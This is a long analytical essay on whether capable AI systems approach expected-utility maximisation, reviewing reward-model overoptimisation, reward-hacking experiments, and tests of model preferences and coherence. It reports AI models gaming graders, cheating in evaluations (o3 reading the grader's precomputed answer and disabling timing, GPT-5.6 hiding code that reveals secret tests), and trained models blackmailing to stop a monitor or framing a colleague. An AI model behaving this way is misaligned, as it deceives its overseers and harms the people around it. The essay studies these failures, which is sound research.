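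Garrabrant claims only that rational agents need not have utility functions, and many updateless agents do have them. The usual versions of updateless decision theory, several of which Demski and colleagues study, choose the policy with the highest expected utility. So we can't infer from reflective stability whether an advanced agent would be a maximiser. Garrabrant also thinks AI systems probably won't be updateless by the time humans lose control, although systems that can easily inspect and modify themselves might soon become updateless. His objection also doesn't show that agents without utility functions are safer, since the couple could compete for a flat in Oslo as hard as any maximiser.

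DragonGod doubts that training leads to maximisers, and argues that the limit of training depends on the task. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe takes very little skill, so unlimited training on it would produce a weak, narrow system. Unlimited training on Go would produce a much stronger but still narrow system. DragonGod expects training on a large and varied body of text to lead towards general intelligence, but not towards expected-utility maximisation.

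### Black holes and bigger bombs

Two forum commenters on a review of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk, disagreed about whether perfect optimisation is relevant to real AI. One argued that giving a good enough optimiser a hard-coded objective would almost certainly lead to an existential catastrophe. The other agreed that perfect optimisers are pathological but said that nobody will train anything remotely like one. This commenter compared the argument to opposing bigger bombs because a large enough bomb would form a black hole and destroy the Earth.

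The argument's defender replied that it doesn't need perfect optimisation, since it works just as well for optimisation significantly better than a human's. The defender added that the bomb argument would be a good one if we knew that some size of bomb would destroy the Earth but not which size. People would then have a reason to stop building bigger bombs, or to find out how to build ones that don't destroy the Earth.

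The reply about bombs is right, but physicists can calculate where that danger begins, and nobody can do the same for AI. A ball of uranium at its normal density would become a black hole at a radius of about 90 million kilometres, which is far larger than any bomb. Our ignorance about AI is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the next system is close to the threshold.

The critic tested the other reply against stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, which is already much better than any human at producing a network that does well in a given environment. The critic argued that even a far better version, trained on a collection of small labelled photographs called CIFAR, would not produce a malicious superintelligence, because it would memorise the photographs long before that. And if tampering with the score took a few dozen steps, the method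 would never find them, because the network would have no concept of tampering. The critic concluded that danger also requires a lot of information about the world, and perhaps interaction with it and a series of progressively harder tasks.

What a system knows can greatly reduce how long it must search. Suppose tampering takes 30 steps, with ten possible actions at each. Blind trial and error would need about 10³⁰ attempts, which at a billion a second would take over 2,000 times the age of the universe. A system that knows what a password is can divide the task into three stages of ten steps: find the password, log in and change the score. If it can tell when it has completed each stage, it needs at most about 3 × 10¹⁰ attempts, which would take half a minute at the same rate.

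The defender then explained that by "optimisation" they had meant something more like intelligence, the ability to pursue goals significantly better than humans can, however the system acquired it. The argument then survives the photograph example, but it applies only to systems that know a lot about the world and use that knowledge to pursue goals, not to all strong optimisers. Language models now learn about the world from text and practise tasks with tools, so they have much of what the critic thought was missing.

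The critic also complained that the argument gave no probabilities and so could not guide anyone's actions. It was equally true, the critic said, that everyone would die if humanity forgot to eat next year. The defender answered that nobody has to work out how to make people eat, but nobody yet knows how to solve the problem of fixed objectives.

### More search against a fixed measure

*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will...*, a forum post, includes an imagined reply in which Yudkowsky says he doesn't care about literal expected-utility maximisation. If that is his view, other limiting cases may be more informative. The simplest is a system that searches ever harder for options that score well on one fixed measure.

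Chess engines are already near this limit by human standards. As the same post points out, an engine can play extremely well without having preferences about anything outside the game. A commenter on Shah's post described how one might still affect the rest of the computer. A chess program that learns how to direct its own search could learn to use up the computer's memory, and the operating system might then shut down other programs to free some. With more memory, the chess program would search more positions and win more often, so training would reinforce the behaviour. This could happen even if the chess program had no information about other programs. Another commenter noted that a simple cap on memory would prevent the problem.

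Studying this limit can show what a measure rewards at its extremes, and the flawed-measure argument depends on this. It tells us little about whether a system would resist shutdown, unless resisting is among the options and raises the score. A system is approaching the limit when further search hardly improves its score and the winning options look unlike anything in its training data or that people would have proposed. A high score alone is poor evidence of this, since a perfect tic-tac-toe player may have searched very little.

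### Longer planning horizons

A server costs €1,000 and saves €100 a month. An agent that counts only the next six months would see a €400 loss from buying it, while one that counts the next two years would see a €1,400 gain. Acquiring money, skills or trust usually takes resources now and brings benefits later, so a longer horizon makes more of them worth acquiring. This can happen even if the agent isn't a maximiser. The *Literature Review* found a link between goals and far-sightedness in almost every work on AI alignment it covered, although the link is less common in the wider literature.

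Another commenter on Shah's post suggested that humans act as if they care less about the distant future than they really do. An AI with a longer time horizon could then offer a trade in which people get whatever they want until the year 2200 and the AI gets everything after that. Humans might accept, and so lose almost the whole future without any conflict.

The limit of a long time horizon is the most useful one for the power-seeking argument, because it shows when the benefits of pursuing an intermediate goal begin to outweigh the effort. To check whether a real system is approaching this limit, testers could tell it that it will run for an hour or for a year, and see whether it puts more effort into acquiring resources in the second case. Stronger evidence would be a system that accepts a disadvantage for a benefit that comes only after its assigned task is over. Completing a long project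 is not enough, since a system might do that by repeatedly taking the obvious next step.

### Agents that build their successors

Armstrong summed up a worry about satisficers in the title of a forum post, "Satisficers want to become maximisers". Take a satisficer that runs a courier firm and accepts any plan expected to deliver at least 90 per cent of parcels on time. Suppose it can also write its own replacement. The argument then goes as follows:

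1. Another satisficer with the same threshold would be acceptable, since it would also be expected to deliver at least 90 per cent. The satisficer can therefore approve of its own kind, a property that *Reflective stability* calls reflective consistency.
2. A maximiser expected to deliver 99 per cent would be acceptable too. The satisficer may build one, so it is not reflectively stable.
3. The maximiser would not normally turn itself back into a satisficer, because that would mean fewer parcels delivered on time.

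If the satisficer has a one in 1,000 chance of choosing a maximiser each day, it has a 63 per cent chance of choosing one within 1,000 days.

This shows only that the satisficer would allow the change, not that it would want it. It has a reason to want the change if it can't find a plan that reaches 90 per cent but a maximiser could. Demanding thresholds are therefore riskier than easy ones. A quantiliser based on human couriers avoids the problem because human couriers do not write maximisers.

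Expected-utility maximisers matter most in the limit where a system can fully redesign itself or its successor, since an agent that began as something weaker might turn into one. Studying this limit can also show which safety restrictions would survive if a system could remove them. A system is approaching the limit when it has some control over its successor's code, training data or instructions, and its changes remove restrictions that lower its score but preserve its goal. Writing better training code because an engineer asked for it would not be evidence of this.

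### Many limited systems acting together

Outsiders cannot make a guaranteed profit from an idealised financial market, and the market wastes nothing that its members could use. Yet in general, no single expected-utility maximiser would behave as the market does. Economists call this the nonexistence of a representative agent. Some critics therefore regard a group of sub-agents as a better ideal than a single maximiser.

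In *ricraz's Shortform*, Richard Ngo argues that people who describe minds as collections of context-dependent values are too eager to rebut the view of minds as rational maximisers. He thinks they ignore the most interesting question, which is how rational agents emerge from such collections. For example, ordinary concern for other people's welfare can develop into a part of the mind that reasons like a strict utilitarian. Describing a system as a collection of context-dependent values may therefore be accurate early on but not later.

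The competition argument depends most on the limiting case of an ideal group of AI systems. Suppose one system sets prices, another orders stock and a third decides whom to hire. Together they could run a company in ways nobody chose, even though none of them plans beyond its own job. Studying the ideal group could show when people would lose the ability to change the group's direction, but not what any one member would do by itself.

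A real group of systems is approaching the limit if it keeps pushing towards the same results when its members change. Testers could remove or retrain one system at a time and see whether the others compensate. They would have to run the systems together, because testing each one separately would not reveal the pattern.

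## Experiments that increase optimisation against a flawed measure

Researchers can approach one of these limits in the laboratory by making a system search ever harder for options that score well on a fixed measure. They choose a flawed measure, vary how strongly the search optimises for it, and judge the results by a second measure that the search never uses. Having people judge many thousands of answers would be expensive, so the best-known experiment used another AI model to provide the second measure.

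### Reward models that stand in for people

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI ran this experiment in 2022 for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as the true scores. They used this model to mark the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those marks and serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model's answers against one proxy and used the large model to measure the true score.

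They did this either by best-of-n sampling, which keeps whichever of n answers the proxy scores highest, or by reinforcement learning. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised answers and those of the starting model. For best-of-n sampling this is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Choosing the best of n answers makes an answer that outscores a fraction u of everything the model might write n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. For the very best possible answer, that factor is n and its logarithm is log n. Most chosen answers fall a little short of the top, so the average logarithm is lower by (n − 1)/n, which gives the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. Using natural logarithms, which measure the distance in nats, the best of 100 answers is about 3.6 nats from the starting model, the best of 1,000 about 5.9, and the best of 60,000 about 10.

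As optimisation increased, the true score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Under best-of-n sampling, the true score closely followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. α sets how fast the score climbs at first, and a larger β makes it peak sooner. In an invented example with α = 1, β = 0.25 and the starting model's average set to 0, the true score is 0.83 for the best of 10 answers, 1.00 for the best of 100, 0.95 for the best of 1,000 and 0.66 for the best of 60,000. Choosing from about 24 million answers would bring it back to 0. Gao and colleagues chose the curve using values of n up to 1,000 and found that it still held when they tested it at up to 60,000.

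Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the true score peaked higher. More data helped too, but proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Under reinforcement learning, the true score followed d(α − β log d), and the model moved much further from its starting point for the same gain, so knowing a safe distance for one method is little help in finding one for the other. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping early, though this result may depend on the training settings.

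Best-of-n sampling is about as far from an agent as a strong optimiser can be. The language model doesn't change. It generates n answers, the proxy scores each one, and a line of code keeps the highest-scoring answer. The proxy ranks pieces of text rather than outcomes in the world, though one could call it a utility function over answers. Nothing in the process plans ahead or protects itself, yet the true score still falls once the selection is strong enough. The harm is small, as with the program that ranked molecules.

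Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. Their design also leaves out any gap between what judges mark as better and what people want. Their example of such a gap is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

### What later experiments changed

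Some newer methods train a language model directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true score. The curve used for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. So overoptimisation doesn't require an explicit score for the search to exploit.

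Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. They proved that, in a simplified model, the largest possible gain in true score grows roughly like

√min(K, log M),

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows and M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation has nothing left to gain. Data then raises the limit very slowly. To double it, a developer would have to raise M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

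They checked this with a true scorer of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak true score followed the predicted curve closely, even when random noise had reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted almost as well as one in the square root of log M, so it is less certain exactly how the score grows than that it grows slowly. The theorem limits only the gain, and doesn't estimate how far the true score falls when a developer optimises too far.

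Fresh data can help more than a larger batch collected at the start. Splitting the same distance d into k stages and retraining the proxy before each one adds β × d × log k to Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning. This assumes α and β stay the same at every stage, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

### Training against automatic graders

Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning on tasks graded by a program or another AI model. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high grade by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task.

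Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of the cause in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. They gave models descriptions of several eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that explained the difference, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A lax grader checks only that the answer labels every train correctly, so a bare list of the eastbound trains passes. A strict grader renames the trains before checking, so the list fails but a real rule still works.

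Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model in the same way, one with a lax grader and one with a strict grader. A gap between the lax and strict scores opened partway through training with the lax grader and kept widening, but it stayed near zero with the strict grader. Since only the grader differed, the lax grader's flaw must have caused the shortcut. The experiment covers one kind of puzzle, so it can't show how common such flaws are elsewhere.

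A program can't simply check answers to questions in medicine and science, so developers often give a grading model a list of criteria instead. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models against a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They used three leading models from different companies as an independent panel. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria for which the trained model had newly earned credit and measured the share that all three panel members rejected.

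With the weak grader, that share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. The weak grader often gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion or only touched on the right topic. On a separate medical benchmark, the score of the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its improvement.

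Even with a better grader, judges who used the list of criteria preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without the list preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete, which the criteria rewarded, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. This is the omitted-attribute problem from the theory of proxies, and it appeared in a 7-billion-parameter model that showed no sign of planning to mislead anyone.

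Companies that train models at scale put a lot of effort into repairing graders. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 collections of training tasks during a single run. Some of the tasks had leaked their own answers. For instance, a program's edit history might contain the correct repair. The developers had audited the tasks before training began, but increasingly capable groups of agents tested them more severely by trying to maximise the reward.

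*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an agent whose only job was to look for exploits. The developers closed the loopholes it found and reran it until it could find no more in any task. This procedure guarantees only that the tasks withstand an agent of that ability, and the model in training may become better at finding loopholes than the agent that checked the tasks.

### Whether stronger models exploit more

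The flawed-measure argument would be more worrying if exploitation grew with capability. Experiments disagree on whether it does. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the true score peaked at almost the same distance for both. Mahmoud and colleagues tested models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against the weak grader in medicine. In all three, the share of undeserved credit started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

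More thinking does seem to lead to more shortcuts. On the train puzzles, GPT-5-mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Shortcuts also increased with difficulty, from 40 on the ten easiest levels to 458 on the ten hardest, across all the models that Helff and colleagues tested. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) similarly found that most of the five models it tested cheated more as games with deliberately planted exploits got harder. Instructions to obey the rules reduced the cheating but didn't end it.

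*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports a contrary result. In one of its tasks, a model could earn a reward either by declaring a program correct, whether or not it was, or by producing evidence of a fault that a checker could confirm. Models that were better at producing such evidence bluffed less.

These results are consistent with each other if whether a model exploits the measure depends on how hard the exploit is compared with doing the task honestly. A more capable model finds both easier. If developers keep giving better models harder tasks, as they have good commercial reasons to do, doing the tasks honestly may stay hard while exploits get easier to find. This is a guess about how tasks and abilities will grow, and none of these experiments tested it.

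### Models that cheat in evaluations

Flawed measures also affect tests of what a model can do. METR, which tests AI models on long software and research tasks, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on another set, where it could see the whole scoring program, and on one task in that set it cheated in every run. When asked to write a fast program, o3 searched the computer's memory for the answer the grader had already calculated, returned that answer, and disabled a mechanism the grader needed to time the program properly.

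Thorstad expects failures of this kind to become rarer as models understand people better, but o3 already seems to have understood what the user wanted. When METR showed it the plan for the fast program and asked whether this followed the user's intention, it answered no ten times out of ten. On the task where METR tried telling it not to cheat, the instruction made almost no difference. It still cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the instructions said the work would help scientists and have real consequences, although METR thought the scenario was contrived enough for the model to notice.

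METR regarded the cheating as fairly benign, because it was easy to spot and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. It was more concerned that systems that optimise for scores might cause harm indirectly, by speeding up research on AI capabilities more than research on AI safety. Capabilities research often has clear measures of success, such as running speed, while safety research mostly doesn't.

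A year later, frequent cheating spoiled METR's (2026) attempt to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes in half of its attempts. METR counted as cheating any use of bugs in the test environment or of strategies that the task forbade. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software for running agents.

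| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the highest estimate is nearly seven working weeks. That is about 24 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, which may be false. Counting it as success credits the model with work it never did and produces a figure far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

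METR had to rely on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open, since OpenAI's monitoring had caught it and would probably catch worse. It would worry more if a later model showed much less of it, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating could teach it to hide the cheating. In an earlier report, METR had recommended fixing the exploit in the scoring program instead.

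### Whether reward hacking spreads

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models which learned to exploit graders in coding tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model whose weights anyone can download. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and included hints about two ways to cheat. One was to end the program before any tests ran. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time.

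Jose and Stastny then tested the models in a range of simulated situations. In one, the model learns that a company is about to install a system that can detect misaligned AI, and has information it could use for blackmail to prevent this. In another, a trading assistant could frame a human colleague for breaking the law, which would lead the board to expand the AI trading programme. Misconduct across the tests rose at about the point in training when the models began to cheat. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, and repairing the flaws in the grader also prevented the increase.

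Changing the instructions also prevented the spread without preventing the cheating. In some runs, the instructions said that the only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. Those models still learned to cheat, but elsewhere they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to. Models optimised against the same flawed grader with or without these instructions, so the strength of optimisation can't by itself explain the wider misconduct. The misconduct seems to depend on what the model learns to associate with cheating.

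This remedy, known as inoculation prompting, has not always worked. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) ran another replication at the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Jose and Stastny note that it found no measurable benefit from such prompts. But the models in this replication rarely misbehaved in any test except the one about framing a colleague, and the margins of error were wide, so the result is weak evidence either way.

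The power-seeking argument predicts behaviour like blackmailing people to stop a monitor and framing someone to gain influence. In these experiments, that behaviour came from ordinary training on a flawed grader, and nobody had shown that the models ranked outcomes consistently. But the companies, emails and colleagues were fictional, and the tests gave the models an obvious opportunity for misconduct. They measure how readily a model takes such an opportunity, not whether it could find one itself or cause lasting harm against real opposition.

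Jose and Stastny also tried to change the models' attitude to cheating before the training began. They wrote roughly 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws, and trained the models on them. In interviews, the models then spoke well of reward hacking, even when the questioner argued back. After learning to cheat, however, they scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. Part of this increase was present before the models learned to cheat. Someone who had only interviewed them would have expected the opposite result.

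## Experiments that test AI models for consistent preferences and goals

Jose and Stastny's interviews gave a misleading picture of how their models would behave. This is a problem for judging whether AI models resemble expected-utility maximisers, because much of the evidence comes from asking models what they prefer.

Researchers have tested models for three properties that are easy to confuse: whether their choices fit a single ranking, whether they err in the same way each time, and whether they keep pursuing a task despite obstacles. None of these implies the others. A person can rank holidays consistently without trying to take one. A clock that is always ten minutes fast makes consistent errors without pursuing anything. A dog will dig under a fence to reach a ball even if its ranking of its toys changes from day to day.

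### Turning choices into a utility function

The best-known evidence that models have consistent preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and showed them in pairs to 23 language models. Each model had to choose the outcome it preferred by answering only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

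They then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers. Their method gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some randomness in the choices. The predicted chance that the model prefers x to y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose the fall in poverty has an average utility of 1, the kayak has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the fall in poverty 84 per cent of the time. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until the predictions match the answers as closely as possible, and the researchers test the result on pairs they had held back. Circular preferences like the fruit trader's would fit badly.

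As models grew larger, the fit improved, their answers became more decisive, and they had fewer circular preferences. Choosing at random between each pair would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. For the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent.

Three further tests came closer to expected utility itself:

- Gambles: the gap between a gamble's fitted utility and the expected utility of its results shrank as models grew.
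- Means to an end: a situation that often leads to a good outcome should have a higher utility than one that rarely does. Larger models fitted this pattern better, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced realistic probabilities with absurd ones, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.
- Open questions: the researchers asked, for example, which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the painting with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

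These results are the strongest evidence that language models move towards expected-utility maximisation as they improve. However, they concern only the answers models give to questions. Because a model must answer "A" or "B", the results also can't show whether it would otherwise leave some pairs of options unranked, which is an important way of falling short of expected-utility maximisation.

When two options were hard to choose between, some models picked "A" whichever option came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpreted this as indifference. When they averaged over both orders, such a pair counted as 50–50, and the fitted utilities predicted other choices better. But a pair that the model leaves unranked would also come out at 50–50. Thornley's test, which adds a small bonus to one option, could distinguish indifference from the lack of a ranking.

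### Indifference, wording and small improvements

The fitted utilities seemed to reveal some disturbing values. GPT-4o, for instance, appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But the main findings of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave a model the extra option of saying it was indifferent.

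This result casts more doubt on the particular values attributed to the model than on its consistency. An agent that counts all lives equally can be a perfect expected-utility maximiser. But if it has to choose, a slight leaning towards one answer may look like a real preference, and a formula that converts such leanings into exchange rates can greatly exaggerate them.

Khan and colleagues also tested five models on 180 questions from international opinion surveys, reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the fitted utilities stayed much the same when they translated their questions into six other languages or changed the punctuation, phrasing and labels.

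Both findings could be right. A list that includes an asteroid impact, a kayak and $500,000 has many pairs in which one option is obviously better, and these pairs keep the overall ranking stable. Wording matters more when the options are close, as on a scale from "agree" to "strongly agree". A model could therefore have a stable view of what is very good and very bad without having precise utilities.

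A harder test is whether a model responds sensibly when an option gets better. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of the original outcomes, wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, and compared all seven versions with each of 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. In an invented example, the seven versions might be countries ranging from one that jails its critics to one that guarantees them space in the newspapers. If the model chooses the original version over a kayak half the time, it should choose the next stronger version at least as often.

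When shown two versions of an outcome side by side, the models identified the better one 97 per cent of the time on average. But when each version was compared with an unrelated outcome, the share of times the models chose it rose or stayed level through all seven versions, from worst to best, in only 59.5 per cent of cases. Larger models did not reliably score higher on this second test. Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, scored 60 per cent, while GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched on scored 58.6 per cent. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model scored highest.

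| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped most of these models, though not GLM-4.5.

The test is very strict about dips, since a single contrary answer out of 20 can make a whole series fail. Most of the series did rise overall, with small dips. But a model also passes if its choices don't respond to the improvements at all. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score but the smallest share of series with a statistically clear trend, 58 per cent. The score is therefore not a reliable way to rank models, but the dips still show that a utility function can fit a model's choices well overall and miss many of the finer ones.

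*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports a similar result for questions about money. For each of the six models tested, no single utility function measured in dollars could produce all of the model's numerical answers to different kinds of question. The disagreements were often large compared with the price, and some reversed which offer the model seemed to prefer. The test assumes that an item's value in dollars doesn't depend on how much money the buyer has, an assumption that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not require.

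### Choices with consequences

Asking a model whether it prefers a kayak or a horse tests only a hypothetical choice, because the model receives neither. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They were more likely to choose the shorter version if the task was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than if it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models.

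In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. Their favourites were questions designed to elicit the kind of text models write when they can write anything. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones, so the trend in *Utility Engineering* does not depend on hypothetical questions.

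These preferences are about the model's own actions, but the power-seeking argument concerns agents that care about how the world turns out. Shah's twitching robot had perfectly consistent preferences about its own movements and no reason to seek money or power. A model that prefers writing metaphors to writing alphabetical lists would have a reason to seek influence only if it also planned ahead to get more of the work it likes.

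Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven models, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. Then they asked the same models to write essays, translations, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Three AI judges compared the entries without knowing which outcome each one was written for.

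| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort against not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The models had room to improve, since they wrote better when urged to. The purpose of the money also had some effect, since they wrote worse when it would fund something harmful. An expected-utility maximiser with the fitted utilities would have tried harder for the outcomes it ranked highly, provided it believed the offer and otherwise preferred to use less effort.

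The result could have explanations other than a complete absence of goals. The models may have treated the sponsor as fictional, or learned that a good assistant does the same quality of work whoever benefits. In three of the four groups of outcomes, the two prizes differed only in whose lives they saved, so the incentive may have been weak. Still, the experiment shows that we can't infer that an agent acts on a utility function from the function's good fit alone.

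### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached the question through mistakes. They asked whether highly capable AI will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions further no goal at all. Their measure uses a standard result from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues define a model's incoherence as variance divided by total error. Variance measures how widely the model's answers scatter around their own average. Total error also includes bias, the distance between that average and the right answer.

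Suppose several AI systems should set a room to 20 degrees, and each does so twice:

| Settings | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 and 24 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 16 and 24 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| 22 and 26 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| 19 and 21 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The first system behaves as if it had the wrong target. The second system's errors add up to the same total, but they point in opposite directions.

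Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, to software repairs, and to questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. For the repairs, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

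In every setting, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Part of the reason could be that hard questions need more thought, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers with more reasoning than usual for that question were clearly more incoherent than those with less, although about equally accurate.

That doesn't show that reasoning causes the inconsistency, since a model may reason for longer because it has already made a mistake. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4, which agrees with what Ajayi and colleagues found for most of their models. Averaging several answers reduced incoherence much more. The variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of answers averaged, and the bias stayed the same.

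The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the second trend as noisy. In the imitation task, larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, as if they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

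They concluded that future AI systems may cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

### Does the hot mess make AI safer?

Critics have argued that the paper overstates its case, and its own numbers partly support them. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model becomes more accurate and less erratic. In the table, the system that chooses 19 and 21 is more accurate and more consistent than the one that chooses 22 and 26, but its incoherence is 100 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the other.

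The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the training goals behind them had no serious flaws. They say that if the goals were badly specified, they would worry about the opposite result, in which the other errors shrink as models improve and the bias from the flawed goal dominates. The flawed-measure argument predicts this. It also fits o3's behaviour on the METR task where it cheated in every run, since averaging the runs would not have removed that error. The researchers therefore see their findings as a reason for more research on reward hacking and badly specified goals.

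The measure compares separate runs of the same task, so it cannot show whether a model was consistent within a single run. Suppose an agent copies itself to another computer in one run out of ten and does something harmless in the other nine. Its behaviour has high variance, but the run in which it copies itself may be perfectly organised. In 100 independent runs, the chance that it copies itself at least once is 99.997 per cent.

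A separate objection is that capable AI will be incoherent but that this does not make it safe. Hägele and colleagues include a survey in which people judged more intelligent creatures and organisations to be less coherent. One critic accepts many of those judgements but argues that a small gain in ability may make up for a large loss of coherence. A nematode worm may be more coherent than a human, in the sense that its few actions all serve the same few needs, but an animal species would be much safer living alongside the worm than alongside humans.

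The critic also thinks people use "coherence" in two senses: how well an agent coordinates its parts compared with how well it could, and how many actions it can combine to get something done. Google is probably less coherent in the first sense than when it had ten employees, but far more coherent in the second. The strict coherence argument requires something like the first sense, while the power-seeking argument depends mainly on the second.

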